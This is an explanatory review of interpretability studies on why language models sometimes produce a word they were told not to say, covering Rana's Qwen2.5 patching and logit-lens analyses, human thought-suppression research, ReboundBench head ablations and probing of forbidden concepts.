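The Llama 2 experiment kept only prompts on which the ban worked well. Rana also studied prompts on which it failed, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with 7 billion parameters and 28 layers. Rana corrected serious errors in the first version of the paper and reran every experiment. The results here come from the revised version unless stated otherwise.

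### Semantic pressure and the violation rate

The study uses 2,500 prompts, each with one natural one-word answer, X, which is the word the ban names. The prompts come in five groups of 500: idioms with the last word missing ("Spill the ___"), facts, everyday knowledge, short creative contexts, and surreal or counterfactual sentences. Another language model answered each candidate prompt without seeing the intended word, and Rana kept only the prompts where its answer matched that word.

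Qwen received every prompt in two forms. The no-ban form asks for exactly one English word and gives the question. The other form adds only one sentence, which tells the model not to use X anywhere in its answer.

Rana calls the probability of X in the no-ban form its *semantic pressure*. It measures how strongly the model is inclined to say the word before anyone forbids it:

$$P_0 = \sum_{v \in V(X)} P(t(v) \mid c)\; P(\text{end} \mid c, t(v))$$

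Here $c$ is the no-ban prompt and $V(X)$ is the set of spellings of X that count. The first factor is the probability that the model writes the tokens $t(v)$ of spelling $v$. The second is the probability that the word ends there. No answer can begin with two of these spellings, so the sum is a probability.

The prompts were meant to be spread evenly over five ranges of pressure, but in Qwen the pressure for a one-word answer is usually either low or high. The lowest range (below 0.2) has 1,004 prompts and the highest (0.8 and above) has 903, while the three in between have 146 to 282 each.

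With the ban in place, Rana sampled 16 answers to each prompt, 40,000 in all, and counted a violation whenever X appeared as a whole word. The violation rate was 5% in the lowest range and 44% in the highest. A logistic curve fitted to all the samples gives

$$p(\text{violation}) = \sigma(-2.95 + 2.76\,P_0)$$

which is 5% at a pressure of 0, 17% at 0.5 and 45% at 1. The curve predicts the average rate in each range well ($R^2 = 0.93$ for the five averages) but says much less about individual prompts, which vary widely around it.

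This relationship doesn't favour any of the three accounts. If the model supports X more strongly, the promoters have further to fall, a suppressor has more to cancel, and a replacement needs more support to overtake X.

### A gap that is partly built in

To analyze the mechanisms, Rana sorted the prompts by the model's greedy answer under the ban, which is the answer it gives when it always picks the most likely next token. A prompt is a failure if this answer contains X and a success otherwise. There were 624 failures and 1,876 successes. The amount of suppression is $\Delta P = P_0 - P_1$, where $P_1$ is the probability of X under the ban.

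Failures had higher pressure on average (0.80, versus 0.39 for successes), so a fair comparison uses prompts in the same pressure range. In the highest range, the ban lowered the probability of X by 0.90 in successes and by 0.19 in failures. Over all five ranges, suppression was 0.63 lower in failures (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.65).

Sorting prompts by whether the ban failed comes close to sorting them by suppression strength, so a comparison of the two groups is not good evidence that weak suppression caused the failures. X normally appears in the greedy answer only if it still has a high probability under the ban, and a high $P_1$ at a given pressure is the same thing as weak suppression.

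Suppose that every prompt had a pressure of 0.95, that the probability of X under the ban was spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that X appeared whenever that probability exceeded 0.5. The average $P_1$ would be 0.75 in failures and 0.25 in successes, so suppression would average 0.20 in failures and 0.70 in successes. The gap would be 0.50 even though the groups differ only in outcome.

Rana acknowledges that part of the gap is built into the definition, but argues that its size and its change of sign at low pressure are not. The argument about size is partly right. The drop of 0.19 in high-pressure failures is almost the same as in the random example. The drop of 0.90 in high-pressure successes is more surprising, because it leaves X with a probability of at most 10% on average, and the definition doesn't require the drop to be that large.

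The change of sign is weaker evidence. In failures with pressure below 0.2, the ban raised the probability of X by an average of 0.41. But a word that starts below 0.2 can hardly become the model's top answer unless its probability rises, so these failures had to show an increase. The definition does not guarantee that any such failures exist, but the model failed on 62 of the 1,004 low-pressure prompts, giving the banned word even though it had been unlikely to do so without the ban.

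The same caution applies to the evidence for what Rana calls priming, where naming X in the ban makes the model more likely to say it. The ban raised the probability of X in 27.2% of failures and 12.8% of successes. Some difference would appear even if priming played no special part in failures, again because failures are the prompts with a high $P_1$.

It is also unclear whether the prohibition causes the increases, because the study has no prompts that mention X without forbidding it. Forbidding X without naming it would be another way to separate the effects of mention and prohibition. Rana recommends such wordings to practitioners ("Do not mention any cities" instead of "Do not say Paris") but leaves testing them to future work.

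### Attention to the ban

The model's failures do not seem to come from attending more to the banned word, X, than to "Do not". Rana measured attention from the position where the answer begins, averaged over heads and layers. X received more attention than "Do not" in 89.6% of failures and 92.6% of successes.

The amounts of attention are also nearly equal in failures and successes. At high pressure, the question's words received 21.1% of attention in failures and 21.3% in successes, the mention of X received 1.1% and 1.2%, and "Do not" received 0.6% in both. So average attention to the parts of the prompt does not explain why some bans fail.

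A few heads could still behave differently. The leading suppressor head in Llama 2 gave 57.1% of its attention to the forbidden word, but it would add only 0.06 percentage points to an average over that model's 1,024 heads. Such a head could be active in successes and inactive in failures without visibly changing the average. In the middle ranges of pressure, the model did attend slightly more to X in successes than in failures in layers 20 to 24. Suppressor heads would produce this pattern, but the study does not break attention down by head.

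Comparing failures with successes also does not test the shared-pathway account. If the heads that retrieve "Paris" attend less to "France" when "Paris" is forbidden, the change should appear when the same prompt is run with and without the ban. Rana reports attention only for prompts with the ban.

### What layer 27 writes

Under the logit lens, failures and successes diverge near the end of the network, whose last layer is 27 (counting from zero). Up to layer 21, X has almost no probability with or without the ban. Without the ban, its probability then rises almost identically in both groups of high-pressure prompts, reaching 0.94 in those that fail under the ban and 0.93 in those that succeed. With the ban, it reaches 0.86 in failures, but in successes it peaks around layer 25 and then falls to 0.22.

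(This drop of 0.71 in successes is smaller than the 0.90 given earlier, probably because the lens follows only the first token of X, which other words can share. Rana repeated the main analyses on 1,071 prompts whose preferred spelling is a single token, and the gap in suppression was about the same, at 0.67.)

A late fall in X's probability could come from a late suppressor or from a rival answer rising late, because the lens returns probabilities, which sum to one. Rana therefore used direct logit attribution to measure how much each layer's attention and MLP contributed to the logit of X. For high-pressure prompts with the ban in place, layer 27's average contributions were as follows.

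| | MLP | Attention | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | +9.7 | −1.2 | +8.5 |
| Failures | +12.4 | −0.8 | +11.6 |

Attention in layers 25 to 27 pushes against X, and Rana reports that it pushes harder with the ban than without it. This is some evidence that a component writes against the word. The MLPs push towards X in every late layer, with or without the ban, but in layer 27 they push 2.7 less in successes than in failures. That difference is much larger than the 0.4 for attention, and it looks like the result of a promoting pathway contributing less.

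Showing that the difference of 2.7 arises under the ban requires the values for the same prompts without the ban. Rana plots these values but gives no numbers, and says only that the two outcomes have nearly identical contributions. If so, the difference does arise under the ban, but its meaning still depends on the starting value the two outcomes share, as three hypothetical values show.

| MLP push without the ban | Change in successes | Change in failures |
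|---|---|---|
| 9.7 | 0 | +2.7 |
| 12.4 | −2.7 | 0 |
| 15.1 | −5.4 | −2.7 |

In the first row, the ban weakens nothing, and failures occur because naming X strengthens the MLP's push. In the second, the ban weakens the MLP's push when it succeeds but not when it fails. In the third, the ban always weakens the push, but not enough in failures. The second row is probably the most accurate, since the ban hardly changes the probability of X in high-pressure failures. But that is a guess from the output, and the numbers behind the plotted curves would show whether it is right.

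Selecting prompts by outcome affects these figures too. The final logit of X is the sum of all the contributions, so any contribution that varies between prompts will tend to be high on the prompts where X wins. The size of the MLP's difference may partly reflect how much its output varies from prompt to prompt.

A difference in scale is easier to rule out. Attribution divides each contribution by the overall size of the final vector, so a larger vector in successes would make every contribution look smaller, including attention's. But attention's contribution against X is larger in successes.

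The lack of figures for the competing answers is a more serious gap. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a single logit can mislead because some components add to many logits at once. Layer 27 adds 8.5 to the logit of X even in successes, where X usually loses. On any prompt where X leads after layer 26 but finishes behind another word, layer 27 must have added more to that other word. This larger boost could explain most of the suppression, as the replacement account claims, or very little of it.

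### A weaker promoter or a response to suppression

Suppose the second row is right, and the MLP in layer 27 pushes less towards X when the ban works. The promoting pathway would then be weaker at its last step, but the ban can reach the MLP only through what attention has brought to the answer position. The ban could weaken the MLP's push in at least three ways.

- Attention writes against X, and the MLP finds less of X to amplify. Its smaller push is then a response to a suppressor, although attribution would credit most of the effect to the MLP.
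- Attention brings in less of the information from which the MLP produces X, or brings in a signal that makes promoting neurons less active. Both belong to the shared-pathway account.
- Attention brings in a signal that makes some neurons in the MLP write against X, while others promote it as before. The total falls although the promoters have not weakened.

The first possibility assumes that this MLP amplifies the leading token. If it instead pushed the leading token down, like the late MLPs that McGrath and colleagues studied, it would push X down less once earlier components had suppressed X, so its contribution to X would rise instead of falling.

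Path patching could help explain why the layer-27 MLP pushes less towards X under the ban. The experimenter would run the prompt with the ban but give this MLP the no-ban outputs of attention in layers 25 to 27, changing nothing else. If the MLP's push towards X returned to its no-ban value, the drop was a response to those attention outputs. To tell a suppressor from a controller, the experimenter could then restore only the part of the outputs that writes directly against X. Rana patched no MLP outputs, so the component with the largest difference has not been tested causally.

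### Patching the residual stream

The patching experiments use 250 prompts, 125 failures and 125 successes, with 50 from each range of pressure. Rana ran each prompt with the ban but replaced the residual stream after one layer, at the answer position only, with its value from the run without the ban. The later layers then ran as usual, and Rana measured the change in the probability of X.

| Residual stream replaced after | Successes | Failures |
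|---|---|---|
| Layers 0–17 | below 0.01 in size | below 0.01 in size |
| Layer 24 | slight rise | −0.15 (the largest drop) |
| Layer 26 | +0.24 | not stated |
| Layer 27 | +0.38 | not stated |

The largest number is the least informative. After layer 27 the model computes only

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h^{(27)})\big)$$

where $h^{(27)}$ is the residual stream at the answer position and $W_U$ holds the stored output vectors. Nothing else enters. If the experimenter replaces $h^{(27)}$ with its no-ban value, the output must be the no-ban output, however the model suppresses words. The change in probability is therefore

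$$\Delta P_{\text{patch}}^{(27)} = P_{\text{no ban}}(X) - P_{\text{ban}}(X)$$

which is just the average suppression in these 125 prompts. The +0.38 would be the same under all three accounts, so it is not evidence that layer 27 causes anything.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) describes the same patch as trivial. Jiang used Mamba-130M, which is not a transformer but also passes a running vector from layer to layer. Replacing the vector after the last layer restored exactly 100% of the original difference in logits, and Jiang used this only to check that the procedure worked. The informative patch was one layer earlier, where the last layer still ran on a mixture of old and new activations. It restored 97.5% of the difference on one task and 98.4% on another.

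In Qwen, the corresponding patch after layer 26 restored 0.24 of the 0.38, or 63%. (The percentages are not strictly comparable, because Jiang measured logits and Rana measured probabilities.) After this patch, everything at the answer position comes from the no-ban run, so the ban can only act through layer 27's attention to earlier positions, which still carry the ban and its effects on the question. Attention in this last layer must therefore be able to reapply the missing 0.14, more than a third of the average suppression, by itself. It might do this by writing against X, promoting a rival, or changing what the MLP in the same layer does.

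Patches at earlier layers work in the same way. For example, replacing the residual stream after layer 20 removes everything the ban has done at the answer position, but layers 21 to 27 can read the ban again from elsewhere in the prompt. Patches up to the mid-20s have small effects, so late layers can produce most of the suppression even when earlier layers have processed the answer position as if there were no ban. This counts against a version of the shared-pathway account in which the ban works only by disrupting an earlier stage of retrieval at that position, but not against a version in which it weakens the late MLPs.

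Layers 0 to 17 may well process the instruction at the positions of its words, and the patch does not change those positions. The zeros for these layers therefore do not show that they are uninvolved. Rana makes the same point.

In failures, restoring the no-ban state lowered the probability of X, by as much as 0.15 after layer 24. Rana takes this as a sign that the ban had primed the word. But the result depends heavily on the choice of prompts, and the average drop does not describe a typical failure. About 70% of all failures (438 of 624) are in the highest range of pressure, where the ban usually lowers the probability of X somewhat. The patching sample draws equally on all five ranges, so only about a fifth of its failures are in the highest one. Low-pressure failures, which almost by definition are prompts on which the ban raised X, therefore count twice as much in the sample as they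 do among all failures.

### Why the attention-only effects are small

In a second set of patches, Rana replaced only the attention output of one layer at the answer position. No patch changed the probability of X by more than 0.10 in either group, so no single layer's attention output carries the whole effect. This result does not count against separate suppressor heads, for two reasons.

Suppression may come from many layers at once, as it does in Llama 2. If so, restoring one layer at a time would make a group of suppressors look weak, especially if the others compensated.

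Measuring the effect in probability can also make a suppressor look weak. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it starts. If X has a probability of 3% under the ban, removing a suppressor that lowers its logit by 1.2 raises the probability only to 9%. The same change in logit would take it from 50% to 77%. When a ban succeeds at high pressure, X has a low probability, so removing even a substantial suppressor produces a small change.

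Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found this to be a practical problem. They repeated the search for the names circuit in GPT-2 small, using pairs of sentences that differ in one name. Patching picked out only one of the two Negative Name Movers when they measured effects as probabilities, but it picked out both when they measured the difference between the two names' logits. They therefore recommend the logit difference, which would be a good measure to use in Qwen's late attention layers. A controller that weakens the promoters would also be hard to see in probabilities, so the small effects do not favour either account.

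### What changed between the two versions

The first version of Rana's paper attributed 87.5% of violations to priming, in which an instruction like "do not say Paris" cues the model to say "Paris". Rana had not checked how often the supposed signs of priming also appeared when the model avoided the banned word.

The revised version lists this among several errors:

- The pressure measure added up overlapping spellings of X, and the code cut the total off at 1.
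- The logit lens applied the final rescaling twice at the last layer.
- The patching code reused a cached state that earlier patches had modified, so the result for one layer could depend on patches to others.
- The confidence intervals treated the 16 answers to each prompt as independent, which makes an estimate look more certain than it is.
- The prompts lacked the chat format that the model expects, and batches of prompts with different lengths lacked the padding needed to line up their ends.
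- The paper described a filter that removed prompts with pressure below 0.2, but the code never applied it.

The contaminated cache was the worst of these problems for the question of mechanism, because it undermined the only causal experiment. In the revised version, every patch runs in a fresh pass without a cache, and Rana confirms that patching nothing does not change the output at all.

In the corrected results, violations still rise with pressure, suppression is still weaker in failures, and successes and failures still diverge in the last few layers. The results no longer support the claim that priming explains most failures. The attention sign is slightly more common in successes, and the ban raises the probability of X in 27.2% of failures, less than a third of the original figure. The ban lowers that probability by more than 0.1 in another 39.9% of failures and by 0.1 or less in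 the remaining 32.9%.

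## Distracting text after "do not mention X"

The corrected results in Rana's paper don't support the first version's claim that priming caused most failed bans. However, the idea that forbidding a thought can bring it to mind has a long history in research on people. In *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression*, Wegner, Schneider and colleagues (1987) had 34 students speak their thoughts aloud for two five-minute periods. Half first tried not to think of a white bear, ringing a bell whenever they failed, and then tried to think of one. The other half did the tasks in reverse order.

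While trying not to think of the bear, the students still thought of it more than once a minute on average. Those who suppressed the thought first had it about 22 times when they were then asked to think of the bear, compared with about 16 times for those who were asked to think of it first. In a second experiment, people who had one particular thought to turn to instead were less likely to become preoccupied afterwards.

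### Ironic processes in people

Wegner later explained such failures in *Ironic processes of mental control* (1994). In his theory, an operating process looks for other things to think about, while a monitoring process keeps checking for the forbidden thought. The operating process takes effort but the monitoring process takes little, so when another task uses up a person's mental capacity, the search for other thoughts weakens while the monitoring continues. The person then becomes more sensitive to the thought they want to avoid. The operating process is closest to the replacement account of suppression in language models, because it works by finding an alternative.

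Later evidence supports only part of this. *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression* (Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2020) pooled 31 studies that compared people suppressing a thought with people concentrating on it. Without an extra task, the thought was much less frequent or accessible in the people suppressing it (a standardised difference of −1.38). With an extra task, such as memorising a number, it was somewhat more frequent or accessible in them (+0.34). After suppression ended, there was a small rebound (+0.19), but it was no longer statistically significant after a correction for bias in small studies.

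The +0.34 depends on the comparison group. An extra task also makes it harder to concentrate on a thought, so part of the difference may come from people who tried to think of the bear and failed. *Reconsidering thought suppression and ironic processing* adds that these tasks make people switch back and forth, which could itself disrupt suppression. *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts* (Niczyporuk, 2025) concludes that healthy people can suppress thoughts and that the evidence for paradoxical effects is not convincing.

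### Nine models and three kinds of distractor

*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025; later published in the proceedings of the Cognitive Science Society) tested nine open models for ironic effects, using a new dataset of 5,000 prompts called ReboundBench. Each prompt consists of a topic, the instruction "do not mention X", and up to 1,024 tokens of distracting text. In one example, the topic is farm animals, the forbidden word is "sheep", and the distracting text says that cows and pigs are often raised for food. The researchers measured the probability that the next token after this text would be X.

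The distracting text came in three kinds. Semantic distractors discussed the topic coherently without mentioning X, syntactic distractors were grammatical filler with little content, and repetition restated the surrounding text without naming X. The researchers treated the length of this text, ranked from 0 (shortest) to 1 (longest), as the model's cognitive load, $\ell$.

Their main measure is the surprisal difference:

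$$\Delta s(\ell) = \log_2 p(X \mid \ell) - \mu_{\text{base}}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{base}}$ is the average of $\log_2 p(X)$ after the longest 5% of distractors. A difference of 1 bit means X is twice as likely as it is after those distractors. The researchers call any positive difference rebound. The table gives the average rebound in bits over the whole range of lengths, with negative values counted as zero.

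| Model | Semantic | Syntactic | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.73 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| LFM2-350M | 2.09 | 2.49 | 0.38 |
| Pythia-410M | 2.89 | 1.62 | 0.21 |
| Bloom-560M | 4.26 | 0.88 | 4.35 |
| OPT-2.7B | 3.61 | 3.50 | 1.49 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2.83 | 2.58 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.33 | 3.64 | 2.35 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 4.06 | 3.80 | 3.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

Mann and colleagues report that semantic distractors cause the strongest rebound and repetition the weakest. The averages across models follow this order (2.65 bits for semantic, 2.17 for syntactic and 1.45 for repetition), but only four of the nine models do. In Bloom, repetition caused slightly more rebound than semantic distractors and almost five times as much as syntactic ones.

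GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, is the clear exception. Its surprisal difference was close to zero or negative, meaning X was often less likely soon after the ban than after the longest distractors. We would expect this pattern if the ban works at first and then wears off. The researchers suggest that the model's training on more synthetic data, or something in its architecture, may be responsible, but they leave the question open.

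In the other eight models the rebound was brief, falling to half its peak at a load between 0.04 and 0.23, depending on the model and distractor. If the distractor lengths are 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024 tokens, with equal numbers of prompts at each, a load of 0.23 corresponds to about two tokens. The 2025 abstract nevertheless says that rebound intensifies with longer distractors. The later version's abstract omits this claim.

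Wegner's theory predicts more intrusions under greater load, so this decline doesn't match the human pattern. Length may also be a poor measure of load. A long text gives the attention heads more positions to attend to and puts the ban further away, but it does not occupy a transformer the way memorising a number occupies a person.

The researchers also measured how sharply each model distinguishes neutral from negative text about the same concept. Rebound lasted longer in models that made this distinction more sharply, with a correlation of about 0.44. With only nine models, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance.

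### Which baseline counts as no ban

The surprisal difference uses X's probability after the longest distractors as its baseline. This assumes that the ban has largely lost its effect by then and X has returned to its natural probability. But a ban may still have an effect after 1,000 tokens. The distractor also changes which word is likely to come next, even when nothing is forbidden. For example, "sheep" may be a natural next word after one sentence about farm animals but not after several paragraphs about cows.

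A second measure in the paper, the suppression score, avoids this problem by comparing prompts of the same length $L$ with and without the ban:

$$S(L) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(X \mid \text{no ban}, L) - \log p(X \mid \text{ban}, L)\big]$$

The score is positive when the ban lowers the probability of X and negative when the ban raises it. The two measures can give conflicting results for the same model. This invented example uses base-2 logarithms, so both measures are in bits.

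| Distractor | Probability of X with the ban | Probability of X without it | Surprisal difference | Suppression score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1/64 | 1/8 | +4 | +3 |
| Longest | 1/1,024 | 1/512 | 0 | +1 |

After the short distractor, the surprisal difference is $-6 - (-10) = 4$ bits. X is 16 times as likely as it is after the longest one, which would count as strong rebound in the study. The suppression score is $-3 - (-6) = 3$ bits, meaning the ban makes X one-eighth as likely as it would be otherwise. This model suppresses X at both lengths, more strongly at the shorter one. The surprisal difference indicates rebound only because the short text makes X more likely with or without the ban.

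A rebound caused by the ban would therefore have to appear in the suppression score. The 2025 paper defines this score and describes matched prompts without the ban, but reports no values for the score. The published rebound figures are compatible with a ban that lowers the probability of X at every length of distracting text.

Even a negative suppression score could come from the mention of X rather than the prohibition, because the matched prompt omits the whole instruction and so lacks both. The rebound is largest just after the prohibition names X, which fits that explanation. Probing studies have also tried to separate the effect of the mention from that of the prohibition.

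The mention itself is a particularly likely explanation here because at least five of the nine models (GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Bloom-560M, OPT-2.7B and GPT-NeoX-20B) are base models, trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions. To such a model, "do not mention sheep" is mainly text that mentions sheep. If "sheep" then becomes more likely, the increase is not necessarily the result of failed suppression. GPT-NeoX-20B and Bloom-560M, both base models, had the most rebound when averaged over the three distractors.

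### Switching off heads in Llama 3

To look for a mechanism, Mann and colleagues switched off attention heads one at a time in Llama 3 8B Instruct and measured how the score of the forbidden word, X, changed. This model has 32 layers and about 1,000 heads, and it was trained to follow instructions. If the score fell when a head was off, that head had been amplifying X, and if the score rose, the head had been suppressing it.

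By this test, 26.7% of the heads amplified X, 29.7% suppressed it and 43.7% were neutral. Most effects were tiny, but a few reached 4 logits in either direction, enough to change the odds of X by a factor of about 55. The researchers attribute 80% or more of the total rebound effect to 15 to 20 heads, mostly in the middle layers.

| Layers (of 32) | Effects on X |
|---|---|
| 0–7 | Heads tend to suppress X |
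| 8–16 | Strong effects in both directions |
| 20 and above | Generally small effects |

The strongest suppressors were around layers 8 to 13, and the strongest amplifiers were in layers 12 to 17. The researchers describe this as an internal struggle in which the early layers suppress the concept, as instructed, and the middle layers partly reverse that suppression. But the strongest suppressors are also in the middle layers, so suppression and amplification are less clearly separated by layer than that description suggests.

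The 80% figure also needs some caution. Because of self-repair, the effects of separate ablations don't simply add up, and the paper reports no test that switches off all 15 to 20 heads together. It also doesn't specify whether switching off a head meant setting its output to zero, which gave noisy results in GPT-2 small. Removing an early head can disrupt much of the later processing, so some early heads may appear to suppress X when removing them has only disturbed the predictions in general. Comparing X's score with those of unrelated words would help rule this out.

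The separate-suppressor account predicts heads that push against X while others push towards it. But the account is about what changes when a prompt forbids X, and the paper describes ablations only for prompts that do. Four hypothetical heads show why the same ablations are also needed when X is allowed. The numbers are each head's effect on the logit of X.

| | With the ban | Without the ban | Change |
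|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Head B | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Head C | +1 | +3 | −2 |
| Head D | +2 | 0 | +2 |

Under the ban, heads A and B both look like suppressors. But A lowers the logit of X by the same amount when the word is allowed, so it explains none of the drop. Heads C and D both look like amplifiers that weaken the ban, but only D causes rebound. C promotes X less under the ban than without it, as the shared-pathway account predicts. The study would still count C among the heads responsible for rebound, even though the change in C's contribution lowers the logit of X as much as the change in B's does.

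Head B is the best candidate for a separate suppressor. But ablation measures a head's total effect, including its effects through later components, so Head B could also be a controller like the S-Inhibition heads in GPT-2 small. Llama 3's strongest suppressors could be controllers too, since they are in layers 8 to 13 and have at least 18 later layers to act through.

This may also be why the location differs from those found in other models. The leading suppressor head in Llama 2 was in layer 18, and in Qwen2.5-7B the attention that wrote against the banned word was in the last three layers. Both studies measured direct effects on the output, which would miss a middle-layer head that triggers late suppressors or weakens late promoters.

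Rerunning the ablations on ReboundBench's matched prompts without the ban would distinguish heads like A from heads like B, and heads like C from heads like D. It would not be enough to show that a head responds to the prohibition, because a copy-suppressing head could also behave like B.

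## Whether a forbidden concept stays readable inside the model

A model can keep a banned concept out of its answer and still carry information about it in its activations. The promoters would keep writing the forbidden word, X, under the separate-suppressor and replacement accounts of suppression, and would write less of it under the shared-pathway account. A linear probe may not reveal this difference when the ban names X, because it can pick up X from the prompt, whatever the model does with it later.

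### Seventeen concepts and five conditions

Ramnauth and Scassellati probed for 17 concepts, including white bears, knives, passwords and self-harm. They wrote 136 short requests, such as "Describe an arctic environment", and used five versions of each, for a total of 680 prompts.

| Condition | Added to the request |
|---|---|
| Absent | Nothing |
| Mentioned | "Include white bear in the description." |
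| Suppressed | "Do not mention white bear." |
| Indirectly suppressed | "Do not mention or allude to a large white mammal living in arctic regions." |
| Unrelated ban | "Do not mention flowers." |

The main model was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. For each concept and layer, the researchers trained a probe to tell texts that contain the concept ("A polar bear stood near the ice shelf") from similar texts that don't ("Snow drifted across the empty ice field"). Some of the texts without the concept were harder to tell apart from those with it, such as "A large animal moved through the snow". The probe's score runs from 0 to 1, and a high score means the activations resemble those from texts about the concept.

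A prompt has many token positions but a probe takes a single vector, so the researchers tried three ways of getting one: averaging the activations over every token, using only the last token, and averaging over the tokens associated with the concept. The probes worked reasonably well on texts that weren't used to train them. With the average over every token, a randomly chosen text about the concept scored higher than a randomly chosen text without it about 92% of the time. With only the last token, it did so about 86% of the time.

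### Mentioned, suppressed and absent

The table gives the average scores at the layer where the suppressed and absent prompts differed most.

| Tokens used | Layer | Absent | Suppressed | Indirectly suppressed | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept's tokens | 4 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| Every token | 1 | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Last token | 3 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.37 |

Ramnauth and Scassellati report that, overall, concepts are most readable when mentioned, somewhat less when suppressed, and far less when absent. The suppressed prompts score highest in every row of the table because it shows the layers where they stand out most, but the ordering holds elsewhere. At the concept's tokens, the suppressed score is between 0.02 and 0.07 below the mentioned score from layer 8 onwards, and at least 0.57 above the absent score. The ban therefore cancels at most about a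 tenth of the increase that comes with mentioning the concept.

A full white-bear effect would make a suppressed concept more readable than a mentioned one. The researchers did not find this consistently, and they claim only that the concept persists.

By contrast, the last token's score under a ban rises sharply in layers 1 to 4 and then fades, while in the mentioned condition it stays high through the middle and later layers. The researchers suggest that the model makes the concept more accessible while it parses the instruction, and that later layers then weaken it.

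The early peak probably has a simpler cause, which is where the concept appears in the prompt. In the example prompts, the ban ends with "white bear", while the request to include the bear ends with "in the description". Attention heads in the first few layers often bring in information from nearby words, so the last token of the ban would pick up information about "white bear" early and the last token of the request would not. This would explain why the mentioned prompts score no higher than the absent ones at layer 3 (0.37 and 0.39). Moving the concept to the end of the request and away from the end of the ban would test this explanation.

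The later decline happens where the model is about to begin its answer, and it doesn't happen when the model is supposed to use the concept. It would fit either a shared pathway that contributes less or a suppressor that removes what the promoters wrote. But a concept can also fade in late layers when nothing forbids it. *The Elephant in the Question* (Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro, 2026) studied open models that generate both text and images, using each model's image generator to draw what a text activation represents. To answer questions such as "On which continent does the biggest land animal live?", a model has to work out that the animal is an elephant, though it never names it. Just before Show-o2 answered, drawings from layer 24 showed the unnamed object for 11 of 15 questions, and drawings from layer 27 showed it for none. When a plain sentence named the object, the drawings showed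 it at both layers in all 15 cases. So a late decline may only mean that the model has moved on to choosing its next word.

### The words of the ban

Averaging over every token creates a more serious problem, which follows from the probe being linear. If a prompt has $n$ tokens with activations $h_1, \dots, h_n$, then

$$w \cdot \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i\Big) + b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (w \cdot h_i + b)$$

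The probe's raw score for the average is the average of its raw scores for the individual tokens, so a few high-scoring tokens can dominate it. Suppose a prompt has ten tokens. The two that spell "white bear" score 18 each, and the other eight, including the last, score −2 each. The average is 2, which corresponds to a probe score of 0.88. The last token alone would get 0.12. A researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the concept is highly active, although there is almost no sign of it at the last token, where the answer forms.

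Most of what the probe detects is present before the model does any processing. The paper counts 33 layers in a model that has 32, so its layer 0 must be the embedding, before any attention head or MLP has run. At the concept's tokens in layer 0, the suppressed and mentioned prompts both score 0.802, because the words are the same and the model has not yet combined them with "Do not" or "Include". The absent prompts score 0.219, which is 0.583 lower. The difference between suppressed and absent is 0.588 after the last layer, though it is larger in several of the layers between.

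Comparison with the mentioned condition doesn't isolate the effect of the prohibition, because those prompts ask for the concept. As in the earlier experiments, isolating it would take prompts that merely mention the concept ("My last essay was about white bears"). Probe scores for the unrelated ban, which the published tables don't include, would also help by showing whether "Do not mention" raises the score regardless of what follows it.

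### Bans that never name the concept

Ramnauth and Scassellati used indirect bans, which describe the concept without naming it, to address the objection that the probe only detects the banned word. The probe's scores still rose well above their level when the concept was absent. The researchers repeated this part of the study on two other models, Mistral-7B and Google's Gemma-7B-IT, and averaged the scores over all layers.

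| Model | Absent | Indirectly suppressed | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

The evidence on direct bans comes only from Llama. In all three models, the difference between indirect bans and absent prompts was smaller in the middle layers than in the early and late layers.

The researchers conclude that word overlap between the prompt and the concept's name cannot be the whole explanation. That is correct, but the indirect bans rule out only a probe that depends on the exact name. "A large white mammal living in arctic regions" carries much of the same information as "polar bear", and a probe trained on sentences about polar bears may well respond to "mammal" and "arctic".

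The difference between indirect bans and absent prompts is largest at layer 0 in Mistral, where it reaches 0.526, and at layer 1 in Llama. At layer 0, the probe's input is the average of all the token embeddings, which contains no information about word order or grammar.

The high scores in late layers could reflect more than individual words. The indirect bans leave the name out of the prompt, but a model that reads the description may still infer that it refers to a polar bear. It would have to do this to understand the ban, and it would presumably do the same if the prompt asked for a large white arctic mammal. A matching set of prompts that used the same descriptions without forbidding anything would show how much of the score is due to reading the description.

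### Attention to the banned concept

Ramnauth and Scassellati also measured Llama's attention to the concept's tokens. They expected these tokens to receive more attention under a ban than under a request to include the concept, but on average they received slightly less. The main text gives averages of 0.001 under the ban and 0.012 under the request, which don't match its reported difference of −0.002. The appendix gives 0.01189 for the request and a difference of −0.00194, so the average under the ban must be about 0.010, and the 0.001 probably has a misplaced decimal point. Attention was therefore about 16% lower under the ban, whereas the main text's averages would imply more than 90%.

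Word order might explain even this. Almost nothing follows the concept's name in the example ban, so few positions can attend to it. If the average includes positions in the prompt, word order alone would reduce the attention the name receives under the ban.

Some individual heads instead gave the concept's tokens more attention under the ban than under the request. The increase was 6.8 percentage points for head 4 in layer 14 and 5.9 points for head 29 in layer 12. Across 129 pairs of prompts, these differences are far too consistent to be due to chance. However, the two prompts in each pair differ in wording and word order as well as in what they ask the model to do.

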